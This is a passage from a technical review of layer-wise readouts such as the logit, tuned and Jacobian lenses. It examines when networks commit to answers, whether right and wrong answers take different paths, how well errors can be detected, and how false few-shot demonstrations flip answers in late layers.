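Each layer has its own matrix A and list of constants b. The constants represent what the later layers add on average. The matrix is included because states may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, according to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation. In the fox example, A could copy the second number to the fourth.

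To train A and b, Belrose and colleagues froze the model and minimised the KL divergence between its final output and the lens's prediction. They started from the plain logit lens and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target was the model's own output, right or wrong, training rewards the lens for using anything that helps predict that output, including cues that no later layer relies on, but not for using information about the correct answer that the model never uses.

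The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted the final output better at every depth. A lens trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the way models store information changes gradually from layer to layer. Removing the directions in the state that mattered most to the lens also tended to change the model's output. The researchers used the lens to show that language models tend to settle on an answer in later layers for examples that took many training steps to learn, as Baldock and colleagues had found for images.

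### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this fitting with a measurement of influence. Their *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from a small change to one number in an intermediate state. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the numbers in the final state, both at the same position in the text and at later positions. A *Jacobian* is the table of these effects: the entry in row i and column j gives the shift in final number i per unit of change in intermediate number j. Averaging such tables over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text gives one matrix J per layer, and the reading is

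softmax(W · norm(J·h)).

If J left every state unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. Because J includes effects on later positions, the method favours words the model is likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next.

In one of their examples, the model must identify Mars before it can answer "red". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments before 58% of depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of depth onward and never ranked "Mars" first. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of word is coming and returns the most likely word of that kind. They also found that the tuned lens's matrix A changed almost nothing in the first third of the model. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constants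 b, which are the same for every input.

The Jacobian lens did better than the other two lenses at finding such intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts. Swapping one concept for another along its directions also changed the model's answer more often than the same swap with the other lenses. But the Jacobian lens is a poor choice for following a classifier's provisional answer, because in most layers of Sonnet 4.5 it matched the model's next-token prediction worse than the plain logit lens did. A post titled *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* also found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

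Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions from the state across a wide band of layers. Performance on questions that needed several reasoning steps collapsed, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on judging sentiment hardly changed. The multiple-choice and sentiment decisions apparently don't depend on the concepts that this lens displays, which is a specific reason for caution when using it to study classification.

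### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow next-word predictions in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded the top prediction at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones.

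Across the four models, about 60–80% of early predictions had changed by the final layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the final output differed from about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most common tokens, and from close to 100% of those outside the hundred most common. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", in which the early layers predict words that are common in general and the later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

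If a lens returned the same common word for every text, the final output would overturn that word at least two thirds of the time, because the ten most common tokens together make up only a third of the final predictions. An overturn rate of 80% therefore doesn't show that the model considered a candidate and rejected it.

It is also unclear whether the guess comes from the model or the lens. When a state contains little about the next word, a tuned lens best matches the final output by returning the average output, in which common words dominate. The constants b can do this alone, as they seem to in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens for bias and found that its average probabilities at early layers match those of the final output, but a lens that ignored the state and always returned the average output would pass that test too. They also retrained the lens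 with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This makes it unlikely that training just gave too much weight to common words, but it doesn't separate the state's contribution from that of the constants. Applying the lens to the average state of each layer, instead of the state for a particular text, would provide the missing baseline.

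The logit lens gives nearly the opposite result for the same layers. Its top predictions there are mostly rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early states and to the large number of rare tokens. Both results are compatible with early states containing very little information about the next word.

Their tasks with fixed answers are closer to ordinary classification. Each prompt contained four solved examples, and the model had to answer with a letter, or with "positive" or "negative". In Pythia-6.9B, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing in the second half. On multiple-choice questions, the leading letter switched repeatedly, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" led on average until the last layer. This default alone could make the model appear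 to settle very early on reviews it finally labels positive and very late on those it labels negative.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without a lens. They took the hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer in the run for a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it later. The switch happened at the layer estimated with the tuned lens in three models, but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed among the lens's top words for sentiment although it was not a permitted answer. The experiment shows when the type of answer becomes fixed, which can be well before one option becomes the top answer.

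Default predictions also complicate the comparison between kinds of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, words such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Some of those early predictions are defaults that happened to be right. Factual answers are better evidence, because names are not defaults. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave an answer three tokens long, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text, as "York" is after "New".

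### The order in which the top answers settle

A commitment layer is only the point where the top-ranked answer stops changing. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2025) studied the layers after that point and found that the second-ranked answer settles next, then the third, and so on down the ranking. They found this pattern in language, image and speech models.

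Part of this order follows from how rankings work. When cat, dog, fox becomes dog, cat, fox, first and second place change together, so second place usually cannot settle before first. It can do so only if the old leader drops more than one place, as when cat, dog, fox becomes fox, dog, cat. Lower-ranked candidates also tend to have closer scores, so a small update can swap them. These effects might explain why *Looking Beyond the Top-1* reports the same order in untrained transformers, whose random weights cannot contain a learned procedure.

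Lioubashevski and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the model works through a series of separate tasks, one for each rank. As evidence, they could predict from the hidden state which rank the model was settling and, by intervening on that state, could make the model move on to the next rank. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* leaves open which parts of the transformer produce this order and how a settled token keeps its rank while later layers continue to add to the state.

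### Image transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It adds one more list, the *class token*, which doesn't correspond to any patch. Attention moves information from the patches into the class token. After the last layer, the classification head (a normalisation and a linear layer with one row per class) takes only that token as input. To use the logit lens, researchers apply the same head to the class token after every layer. This gives a probability for each class at each layer, with no irrelevant vocabulary words to exclude.

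The class token starts with the same learned values for every image, so before the first attention step the lens returns the same class for all of them, and any agreement with the final answer is a coincidence. The patches may also contain enough information to identify the object before attention has moved that information to the class token, so the commitment layer can come later than the first layer where the object is identifiable. The head can be applied to the patches instead, but in a network that classifies from the class token, it was never trained on them.

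### TabPFN-3: a table classifier with 24 readable layers

The largest study of prediction paths through a model's own output layer is by Gong and colleagues (October 2026). They studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of tables. It takes labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. It compresses each row to 512 numbers, which pass through 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

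The output stage compares an unlabelled row with all the labelled ones and gives each labelled row a weight. The probability of a class is the total weight of its rows. If three labelled patients get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third are healthy, the predicted probability of "healthy" is 0.7. The model averages six such comparisons. Gong and colleagues applied this stage to the states at every layer. It is more adaptable than a logit lens because the labelled rows pass through the same layers as the unlabelled one. At layer 5 it compares layer-5 states with each other, whereas a logit lens compares them with the same fixed parameters it uses at every layer.

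They ran the model on 272 datasets and sorted the paths of 105,801 test rows into five types, using the predictions at layers 9, 13 and 23 and the total number of changes. The last column of the table shows how clear-cut the rows are, measured as the distance to the nearest row of another class divided by the distance to the nearest row of the same class. A value below 1 means that the nearest row belongs to another class.

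| Path type | Rule | Share of rows | Median distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stable | Final class at layer 9, at most one change in total | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| Transient switch | Final class at layer 9, two or more changes in total | 15.8% | 1.03 |
| Intermediate switch | Another class at layer 9, final class at layer 13 | 5.3% | 0.97 |
| Late switch | The same wrong-for-the-end class at layers 9 and 13 | 5.8% | 0.96 |
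| Multi-switch | Three different classes at layers 9, 13 and 23 | 1.0% | 0.81 |

At least 12% of rows therefore changed class after layer 9. The share could be as high as 28%, because the transient type includes both rows that left their final class after layer 9 and rows that changed class twice before it. Multi-switch paths have a low share partly because they need three classes, so they cannot occur in a two-class table. In the easiest third of the datasets, 86.3% of rows were early stable, compared with 54.2% in the hardest third.

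These types don't use the true labels, so a late switch may reverse a right answer or correct a wrong one. The Retain and Rescue rates separate the two cases. Among the most ambiguous rows, 83.2% of the answers that were right at layer 9 stayed right, and 30.4% of the wrong ones became right. Among the clearest rows, the figures were 95.9% and 50.2%. The later layers therefore reversed about one in six right answers for the most ambiguous rows and one in 24 for the clearest. At these rates, the later layers raise the ambiguous group's accuracy only if fewer than roughly 64% of its rows were right at layer 9. As the first section noted, that group's accuracy did rise, and by more than that of the clear rows.

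To check whether the gain from depth came from the readout, Gong and colleagues also trained a separate linear readout for each layer. The table shows average accuracy on 72 of the datasets.

| Layer | Model's own readout | Readout fitted to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| 9 | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| 13 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| 17 | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| 21 | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| 23 | 87.4% | 85.6% |

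From layer 2 to the end, accuracy rose by 7.0 points with the model's own readout and by 3.4 points with readouts fitted to each layer. Depth therefore helps even when each layer has its own readout. Most of the fitted readouts' gain came by layer 13, after which they gained 0.9 points and the model's own readout gained 2.6. Much of the late improvement may therefore come from the states becoming better suited to the output stage. The fitted readouts can understate what a layer contains, since they were fitted on only half of the test rows and did worse than the model's own readout at the end.

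A probe's results depend heavily on which information it reads. Gong and colleagues trained another probe only on what the attention step adds at each layer, leaving out the accumulated state. On the 105 datasets with more than two classes, its accuracy was 46.0% at layer 0, 71.8% at layer 2 and 60.0% at layer 23. From this probe alone, the model would seem to be at its best after three layers and worse by the end.

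Gong and colleagues measured how much the states keep changing after the class has settled. For the early-stable rows in 60 datasets, they counted the independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation between states. The number rose from 22.8 at layer 9 to 28.0 at layer 20, then fell to 13.3 at the last layer. About 69% of the total movement between layers came after layer 9, only slightly more than the 61% expected if movement were spread evenly across layers. The last six steps accounted for 44% of the movement, well above the 26% expected from an even spread.

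Some of this late change improves the probabilities without changing the class. Between layers 13 and 23, the average loss of the model's own readout fell from 0.408 to 0.284. The loss of the fitted readouts rose from 0.409 to 0.466, which again suggests that the last layers mainly prepare the state for the output stage. The states also moved away from the boundaries between classes. From layer 20 to layer 23, the gap between a row's similarity to its closest class average and its similarity to the second closest grew from 0.147 to 0.247.

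When Gong and colleagues stopped the model at layer 13, accuracy tended to fall more on datasets whose rows committed later (a rank correlation of 0.55). This correlation follows partly from the definition of commitment, because stopping at layer 13 cannot change the accuracy on a dataset whose rows have all committed by then.

They also tested whether the layers are interchangeable. Applying one layer repeatedly, in place of the full sequence, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.8 points over ten datasets. Most of that came from three datasets, which lost 20 to 31 points. The other seven lost 1.8 points on average, and on one of them the repeated layer did slightly better than the full sequence. Changing the order of the layers lowered accuracy more, from 80.6% to 65.0% when they were shuffled and to 68.2% when they were reversed, across 60 datasets. These tests show that the later layers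 of this model do more than repeat the same operation. A model trained from the start with one repeated layer might still do well, because the layers in these tests may have failed only because they received states unlike those they were trained on.

### How the lens moves the commitment layer

The logit lens comes closer to showing which answer the output layer would give if the network stopped at a certain depth, while the tuned lens comes closer to showing which answer the network will probably give in the end. The two can place the commitment layer at very different depths. The example in the first section reads as cat for three layers and then as dog. If the input is a photograph and the later layers usually favour dog, whatever the photograph, by the average amounts in the second row, a lens with trained constants adds those amounts to the lead.

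| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of cat in the logit lens | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Average change still to come | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Corrected lead | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.5 |

In the logit lens, the classifier commits to its answer for the photograph at layer 4. With the correction, it commits at layer 1. If the photograph shows a cat, the logit lens indicates a late reversal, while the corrected reading indicates that the classifier was wrong from the start. Layer 4 lowers the lead by 3 for this photograph and by 2.5 for the average photograph, so very little of the apparent reversal is specific to this one. Researchers should subtract the average change before reporting a late reversal from a logit lens.

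The tuned lens can instead place the commitment layer too early. If it returns "red" because the question is about a colour and red is a likely colour, this will happen on every question whose answer is red. Questions with less likely answers would reveal the error. Neither lens tests whether later layers use the answer it displays, and experiments that remove layers contradict some lens readings.

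The choice of lens matters least at the end of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses almost never agreed on the top word in the first third of the model, and the tuned lens gave different readings from the other two until about 92% of the way through. All three converged on the model's output in the last few layers. A reversal in those layers should therefore look much the same through any of the lenses, but a reversal in the middle of the network may show up in only some of them.

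## Whether right and wrong answers take different paths

Counting reversals requires the correct labels, which nobody has when a network is in use. An answer's path through the layers would be more useful if it could be used to detect errors without those labels. Wrong answers might settle at later layers than right ones, or change more often before settling. Even if either difference holds on average, the two groups may overlap too much to identify individual errors, so detection has to be tested separately.

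### The score a path has to beat

An error detector gives each input a score, such as its commitment layer, and treats high scores as signs of error. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Of the four cat images in the first section, the network gets images 2 and 4 wrong, settling at layers 4 and 1, and images 1 and 3 right, settling at layers 2 and 5. Pairing each error with each right answer gives four pairs. The error settles later in only one of them (image 2 against image 1), so the commitment layer has an AUROC of 0.25, which is below chance.

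A high AUROC doesn't show that the earlier layers are useful, because the output's highest probability also tends to be lower for errors and takes no extra computation to obtain. Baldock and colleagues found that images that settle late tend to have a smaller gap between their top two logits, so a late commitment may add nothing to the output's confidence. For language models that write out their reasoning, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds two more easily obtained signals, the length of the solution and the difficulty of the question. To be useful, a path has to predict errors better than such signals do, or improve the prediction when combined with them.

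### Do wrong answers settle later?

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens on five language models answering multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They averaged the probability of the model's eventual answer at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. Both curves rise abruptly at the same layers, and the curve for wrong answers stays somewhat lower afterwards. Commitment is also most frequent at similar depths in the two groups. Using wrong answers as a proxy for uncertainty, Kim and colleagues conclude that models reach their answers at certain layers largely regardless of uncertainty.

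In their data, wrong answers do tend to settle slightly later than right ones. For each model and dataset, counting different versions of a dataset separately, they computed the correlation between being wrong and settling late. It is positive in 81 of 85 combinations, with a median of 0.25. (According to the paper's text, 80% of the correlations are below 0.3, but in its table only 58 of 85 are, or 68%.) If right and wrong answers were equally common, and their commitment layers followed bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.25 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64, meaning that in about 64% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would settle later.

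The real difference may be larger than this method shows. Averaging hides individual paths, and a readout that compares only the option letters could miss a difference in when the model selects an option's content. The gap between right and wrong answers was wider on datasets where a model did better. This trend was statistically significant in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but not in the two largest models.

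Comparing right and wrong answers with the same final confidence gives a stricter test. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compare answers to open factual questions, including only those to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Right and wrong answers followed overlapping paths, and both settled in the last 15% of the network (layers 27 to 31 in 32-layer models). Huang and colleagues found no early warning of the errors. For the instruction-tuned models, however, they kept only errors that recurred in at least five repeated samples, which excludes less stable errors.

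Wrong answers seem to settle later on average, both in Baldock and colleagues' image networks and in most of the 85 combinations. But the delay in language models is small, and it disappeared among equally confident answers, so it may only reflect lower confidence.

### Do wrong answers flip more often?

The link between flips and difficult images, mentioned in the first section, comes from three models that *What do your logits know?* asked whether a photograph contained a certain object. The researchers added Gaussian noise, motion blur or a glass-like distortion at increasing strength, and for each distortion the average number of flips rose steadily with the strength. The link with the object's salience comes from undistorted photographs. (GPT-5 rated salience from the list of objects in the photograph, without seeing it.)

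These counts compare harder images with easier ones, not wrong answers with right ones. Noise did cause errors in a companion test with computer-generated scenes, where it pushed answers from yes to no and accuracy on objects that were present fell toward zero. But weak evidence can cause both flips and errors without either being a sign of the other. When the probability of yes stays near 50%, small updates can flip the answer, and the final answer may be right or wrong. If the probability ends near 50%, the output's confidence already shows that the answer is doubtful.

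*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, connects the shape of a path to correctness more directly. It applies the logit lens to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, on 2,500 sentences from news, science, stories, social media and code. At each layer, it records the rank of the true next token among all vocabulary tokens, and then it sorts the paths into three types.

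| Path type | Movement of the true token | Share of tokens | Ranked first at some layer | Mean final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Early | Rises steadily, top 100 before the midpoint | 17% | 47.4% | 0.166 |
| Flat or Erratic | Stays low, or moves up and down | 66% | 41.5% | 0.142 |
| Late Rise | Rises sharply only in the last quarter | 17% | 27.8% | 0.035 |

The model's final answer was wrong on 86.1% of Late Rise tokens, even when synonyms counted as correct. Rathi gives no matching figure for the other two types, and a model this small gets many next words wrong anyway. In the table, Late Rise tokens have a mean final probability only about a fifth as high as Smooth Early tokens, although the project describes Late Rise as a failure that final probabilities cannot detect.

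The project also builds an uncertainty score from the paths, whose main component is the share of layers at which the true token is among the top ten. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. Computing the score requires knowing the true token, so it cannot be used as a detector. If the true token is known, checking whether it ranks first at the last layer is enough to give an AUROC of 1 for exact matches. Even though it uses the true token, the score did worse than the final probability where that probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.601 against 0.837).

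The claim that wrong answers flip more often has mostly indirect support. Kaya and colleagues' confusion score was higher for errors, but it measures how far the internal classifiers' predictions differ from the final output, not how often the prediction changes between neighbouring layers.

### How much the earlier layers add

Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, tested a detector that predicts whether a network has misclassified an image, without using that image's label. They froze ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 24 layers, and trained a linear classifier, or head, on each of its last several layers. From each head, they took the logit of the network's final class and the highest logits among the other classes. They added seven summaries of the path across layers, including how often the top class switches, how many classes ever lead, how evenly the lead is spread among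 them, how much the set of leading classes changes from layer to layer, and the commitment depth. The detector is a linear classifier that takes all of these features as input.

Errors can be rare, so Beigelman and Freiman measure error detection with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. AUCPR averages precision over all levels of recall. A random detector's AUCPR equals the error rate, so scores are not comparable between datasets.

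| Dataset | Error rate (chance) | Best final-layer score | Score with earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.203 | 0.610 | 0.646 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.069 | 0.420 | 0.443 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.445 | 0.728 | 0.723 |

Most of the improvement over chance comes from the final layer. Adding the earlier layers raises the score by 0.036 on ImageNet and 0.023 on CIFAR-100, and lowers it by 0.005 on Places365. (The paper reports a gain of 0.027 on CIFAR-100, but that is relative to a classifier trained on the highest final logits, which did slightly worse than the plain gap between the top two logits.) The CIFAR-100 gain could be due to chance, since the test set had 1,500 images and only about 104 errors. The ImageNet gain is more convincing because it is larger and the test set had about 1,500 errors.

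It is less clear that the ImageNet gain comes from depth, because the heads learned from about 34,000 labelled images that the final-layer detectors did not use. A useful control would be an extra head on the last layer, trained on the same images, which might give some of the same improvement.

Adding the path summaries to the layer logits lowered AUCPR by 0.011 on average when the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, but raised it by 0.016 on average when the detector moved to another dataset. The full detector also lost less performance in such transfers than the other methods, while a linear probe on the hidden states lost much more. A new dataset still required new labels, because Beigelman and Freiman retrained the heads for it and reused only the final step, which turns logits and summaries into an error prediction.

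*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used similar information from the logit lens to predict whether a language model's answer was right. At every layer, it recorded how spread out the probabilities were and how highly the lens ranked the token that the model went on to produce. Unlike the ranks in *LayerLens*, these measures can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Across six models, the forest's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, and between 0.71 and 0.94 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

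The main baseline was the model's own confidence rating, from 0 to 100. This was close to chance for some models, but when Llama 3 8B rated its own answers on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.783, against 0.790 for the random forest. The final layer's probabilities are a harder baseline to beat, and the final-layer features were the most important ones in the forest. Liu and colleagues also trained one forest on the last layer only and another on all the other layers. The forest without the last layer did better for every model, but it had many times more features, including those from the second-to-last layer, so the result does not show that the shape of the path matters.

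*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using the path. It follows the direction of what each feed-forward network adds to the hidden state, rather than provisional answers. One feature divides the distance between the start and end of this path by the total length of its steps, so two equal steps give 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Other features measure whether a layer's update points toward the final sum or against it. A sparse linear model, which gives most features no weight, combines them with the language model's final confidence.

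The tests covered nine models and five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. Each score is an average of error rates, calculated for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on through the full set. The path features improved on the highest output probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. On questions about document summaries, every model improved by about 10 to 21 points, and the average error rate for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 30.3% to 10.1%. On reading comprehension, where the output probability already worked well, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +0.8 points.

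These gains are much larger than those on images, but the comparison favours the path, because the combined model was trained on 8,000 labelled questions per dataset while the output probability involved no training. Some of the gain may come from learning which kinds of answer a model tends to get wrong. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the final logits of all four options, like the one in *LogitDynamics*. Eusebi and colleagues also report that the updates differ between right and wrong answers with the same confidence. This need not contradict Huang and colleagues, who compared logit-lens readings, because updates can differ in directions that the output layer does not use.

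Probes that read hidden states mostly show small gains over signals that are easier to obtain. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a detector that used only the text. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports 0.842 for a probe and 0.838 for output confidence in the code model DiffuCoder, but 0.677 and 0.703 in another code model, Qwen2.5-Coder. A probe can also succeed simply by recognising hard questions. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* included difficulty among the easily obtained signals, hidden states early in the reasoning added little when comparing answers to different questions, although they could still separate a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

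Detectors can find individual errors much better than chance, but most of that ability comes from the output. There is fairly good evidence that adding information from earlier layers improves detection, though the evidence is weak for flips and late commitments in particular.

### Being right and standing by an answer

A probe trained to predict errors may instead detect something correlated with them. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this distinction in Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model. The model first answered a factual question with four options, then chose, in response to a second prompt, whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran trained linear probes on the hidden state just after the answer, before the second prompt.

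| Target of the probe | Before the answer | After the answer | Confidence signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will stand by its answer | 0.68 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |
| Whether the answer is right | 0.53 | 0.66 | about 0.66 |

The figures are AUROCs at the best layer. The last column combines the model's stated confidence with the probabilities it gave to the options. The hidden state contained much more information about the coming decision than these signals did, but no more about correctness. The two probes also used almost perpendicular directions in the hidden state. Kumaran found the same broad pattern in Gemma 3 27B.

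The model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a probe for whether it withholds an answer would also detect some errors, but would miss the wrong answers it gives. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two probes differ. The model itself produces a refusal, so the computation behind it must appear somewhere in the hidden states. Correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which a model need not represent. In the small models the paper studies, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the question, which was within the variation between test splits.

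### Errors without any disagreement

In the running example, the classifier's answer for image 4 is "dog" at all six layers, although the image shows a cat. The table shows three of the summaries from *LogitDynamics* for each of the four images.

| Image | Output | Share of steps with a switch | Share of layers with the most common class | Commitment depth (0 = first layer, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
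| 1 | right | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Image 4 has exactly the same values for switches, agreement and commitment as an ideal right answer, such as a cat that the network calls cat at every layer. Any rule based only on these values must therefore flag both images or neither, whatever the threshold, and adding more layers of the same kind would not change this.

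This limits the AUROC of such a detector. Suppose that a share s of errors and a share t of right answers never change class, and that the detector gives all of them its lowest score. Even if it ranks every other error above every right answer, its AUROC cannot exceed

1 − s(1 − t/2).

If 30% of errors and 70% of right answers never change, for example, the limit is about 0.81.

The output's confidence may still reveal some of these errors. For example, a network might give dog a probability of only 0.40 and cat 0.35 at every layer, so its answer never changes but is doubtful throughout. But if dog has a high probability at the output too, confidence won't reveal the error either. Comparing the answer with those of other networks may not help, since Baldock and colleagues found images on which many networks commit early to the same wrong class.

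Repeated sampling from a language model has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that an instruction-tuned model had answered wrongly with a probability of at least 0.95. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same false answer. A detector based on disagreement in meaning between samples had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones. Such confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. In Mistral-7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366 out of 22,267 questions. Unlike the answer for image 4, these errors settled late in the logit lens. Equally confident right answers also settled late, so the path could not separate the two.

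A detector trained on labelled errors can use other information, such as features of pictures that the network often mistakes for dogs, so it could flag image 4 even if the layers agree. However, the trained probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* overlooked errors caused by gaps in the model's abilities more often than it overlooked near misses.

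## Inputs that pull the network toward two answers

When a network makes an ordinary mistake, it is hard to tell what in the input supported the wrong answer. Researchers can get around this by building the conflict themselves. They take an input the network handles well and add something that favours one particular wrong answer, such as mislabelled examples, a user's mistaken opinion or a text that contradicts a picture. The same input without the addition serves as a control. At each layer, they compare the two answers, often with the log ratio

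log [P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)],

which is positive where the right answer leads. If the altered input follows the control for several layers and then drops below zero, it shows a late reversal with a known cause. If it never rises above zero, the right answer never led, and there was nothing to reverse.

### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt ran the first experiment of this kind on language models in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They used few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. The questions came from 14 text classification datasets, on topics such as sentiment, hate speech and news. One version of the prompt labelled every demonstration correctly. The other swapped the labels by a fixed rule so that, for example, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

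When the demonstrations in a prompt are labeled by a false rule, the model starts to follow that rule. On tasks with more than two classes, as the number of demonstrations grew to 40, GPT-J, a 28-layer model, became about twice as likely to choose the label the false rule predicts. Its accuracy was then 28 points lower than with correct labels. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and prompts with half the labels correct lowered it by 12.

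Halawi and colleagues read the intermediate answers of 11 models with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false labels. In later layers, it kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones. They call the point where the two accuracies diverge the *critical layer*, and measure it as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J it was layer 13 or 14 for all but two datasets, and in Pythia-6.9B it was layer 9.

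The accuracy measure reduces the risk that a biased lens will produce false reversals. On two-class tasks, an answer counts as correct when the correct label's probability is above that label's median for the dataset, which cancels any constant preference for one label.

Halawi and colleagues then removed the late layers by zeroing what those layers add to the hidden state. They also tried removing only the late attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) or only the late feed-forward networks. The table shows average accuracy over the 14 datasets.

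| Model, last layer kept whole | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 30 | false | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT2-XL, 30 | correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-J, 16 | false | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J, 16 | correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 32 | false | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
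| GPT-NeoX, 32 | correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late layers raised accuracy with false labels by 10.3 points and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct ones. Removing just the late heads did nearly as well, while removing the late feed-forward networks hardly helped. With false labels, the late layers must therefore have changed at least 10.3% of all answers from right to wrong, or more than one in five of those that were right at layer 16. The effect is much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where the gain of 0.9 points is smaller than its standard error.

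Even without its late layers, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate with false labels than with correct ones. So more than half of the accuracy loss had occurred by layer 16, and late reversal explains only the rest.

The early layers' right answers seem to come from what the model learned about the label words in training. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews, again with false demonstrations, the answers read from the early layers were no better than chance.

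### How an attention head copies a false label

An attention head gives the earlier positions in the text weights that add up to 1 and copies information mainly from the positions with the largest weights. An *induction head* matches the current passage to a similar earlier one and raises the probability of whatever followed the earlier one. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do this with labels, which they call *false induction heads*.

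In one toy task, a model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. For example, the demonstrations might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" before the model has to label beet. A false induction head at the last position then gives large attention weights to the labels that followed the other vegetables, and adds a vector to the hidden state that raises the logit of "sport". If the demonstrations were correct, the same operation would raise the logit of "vegetable" instead.

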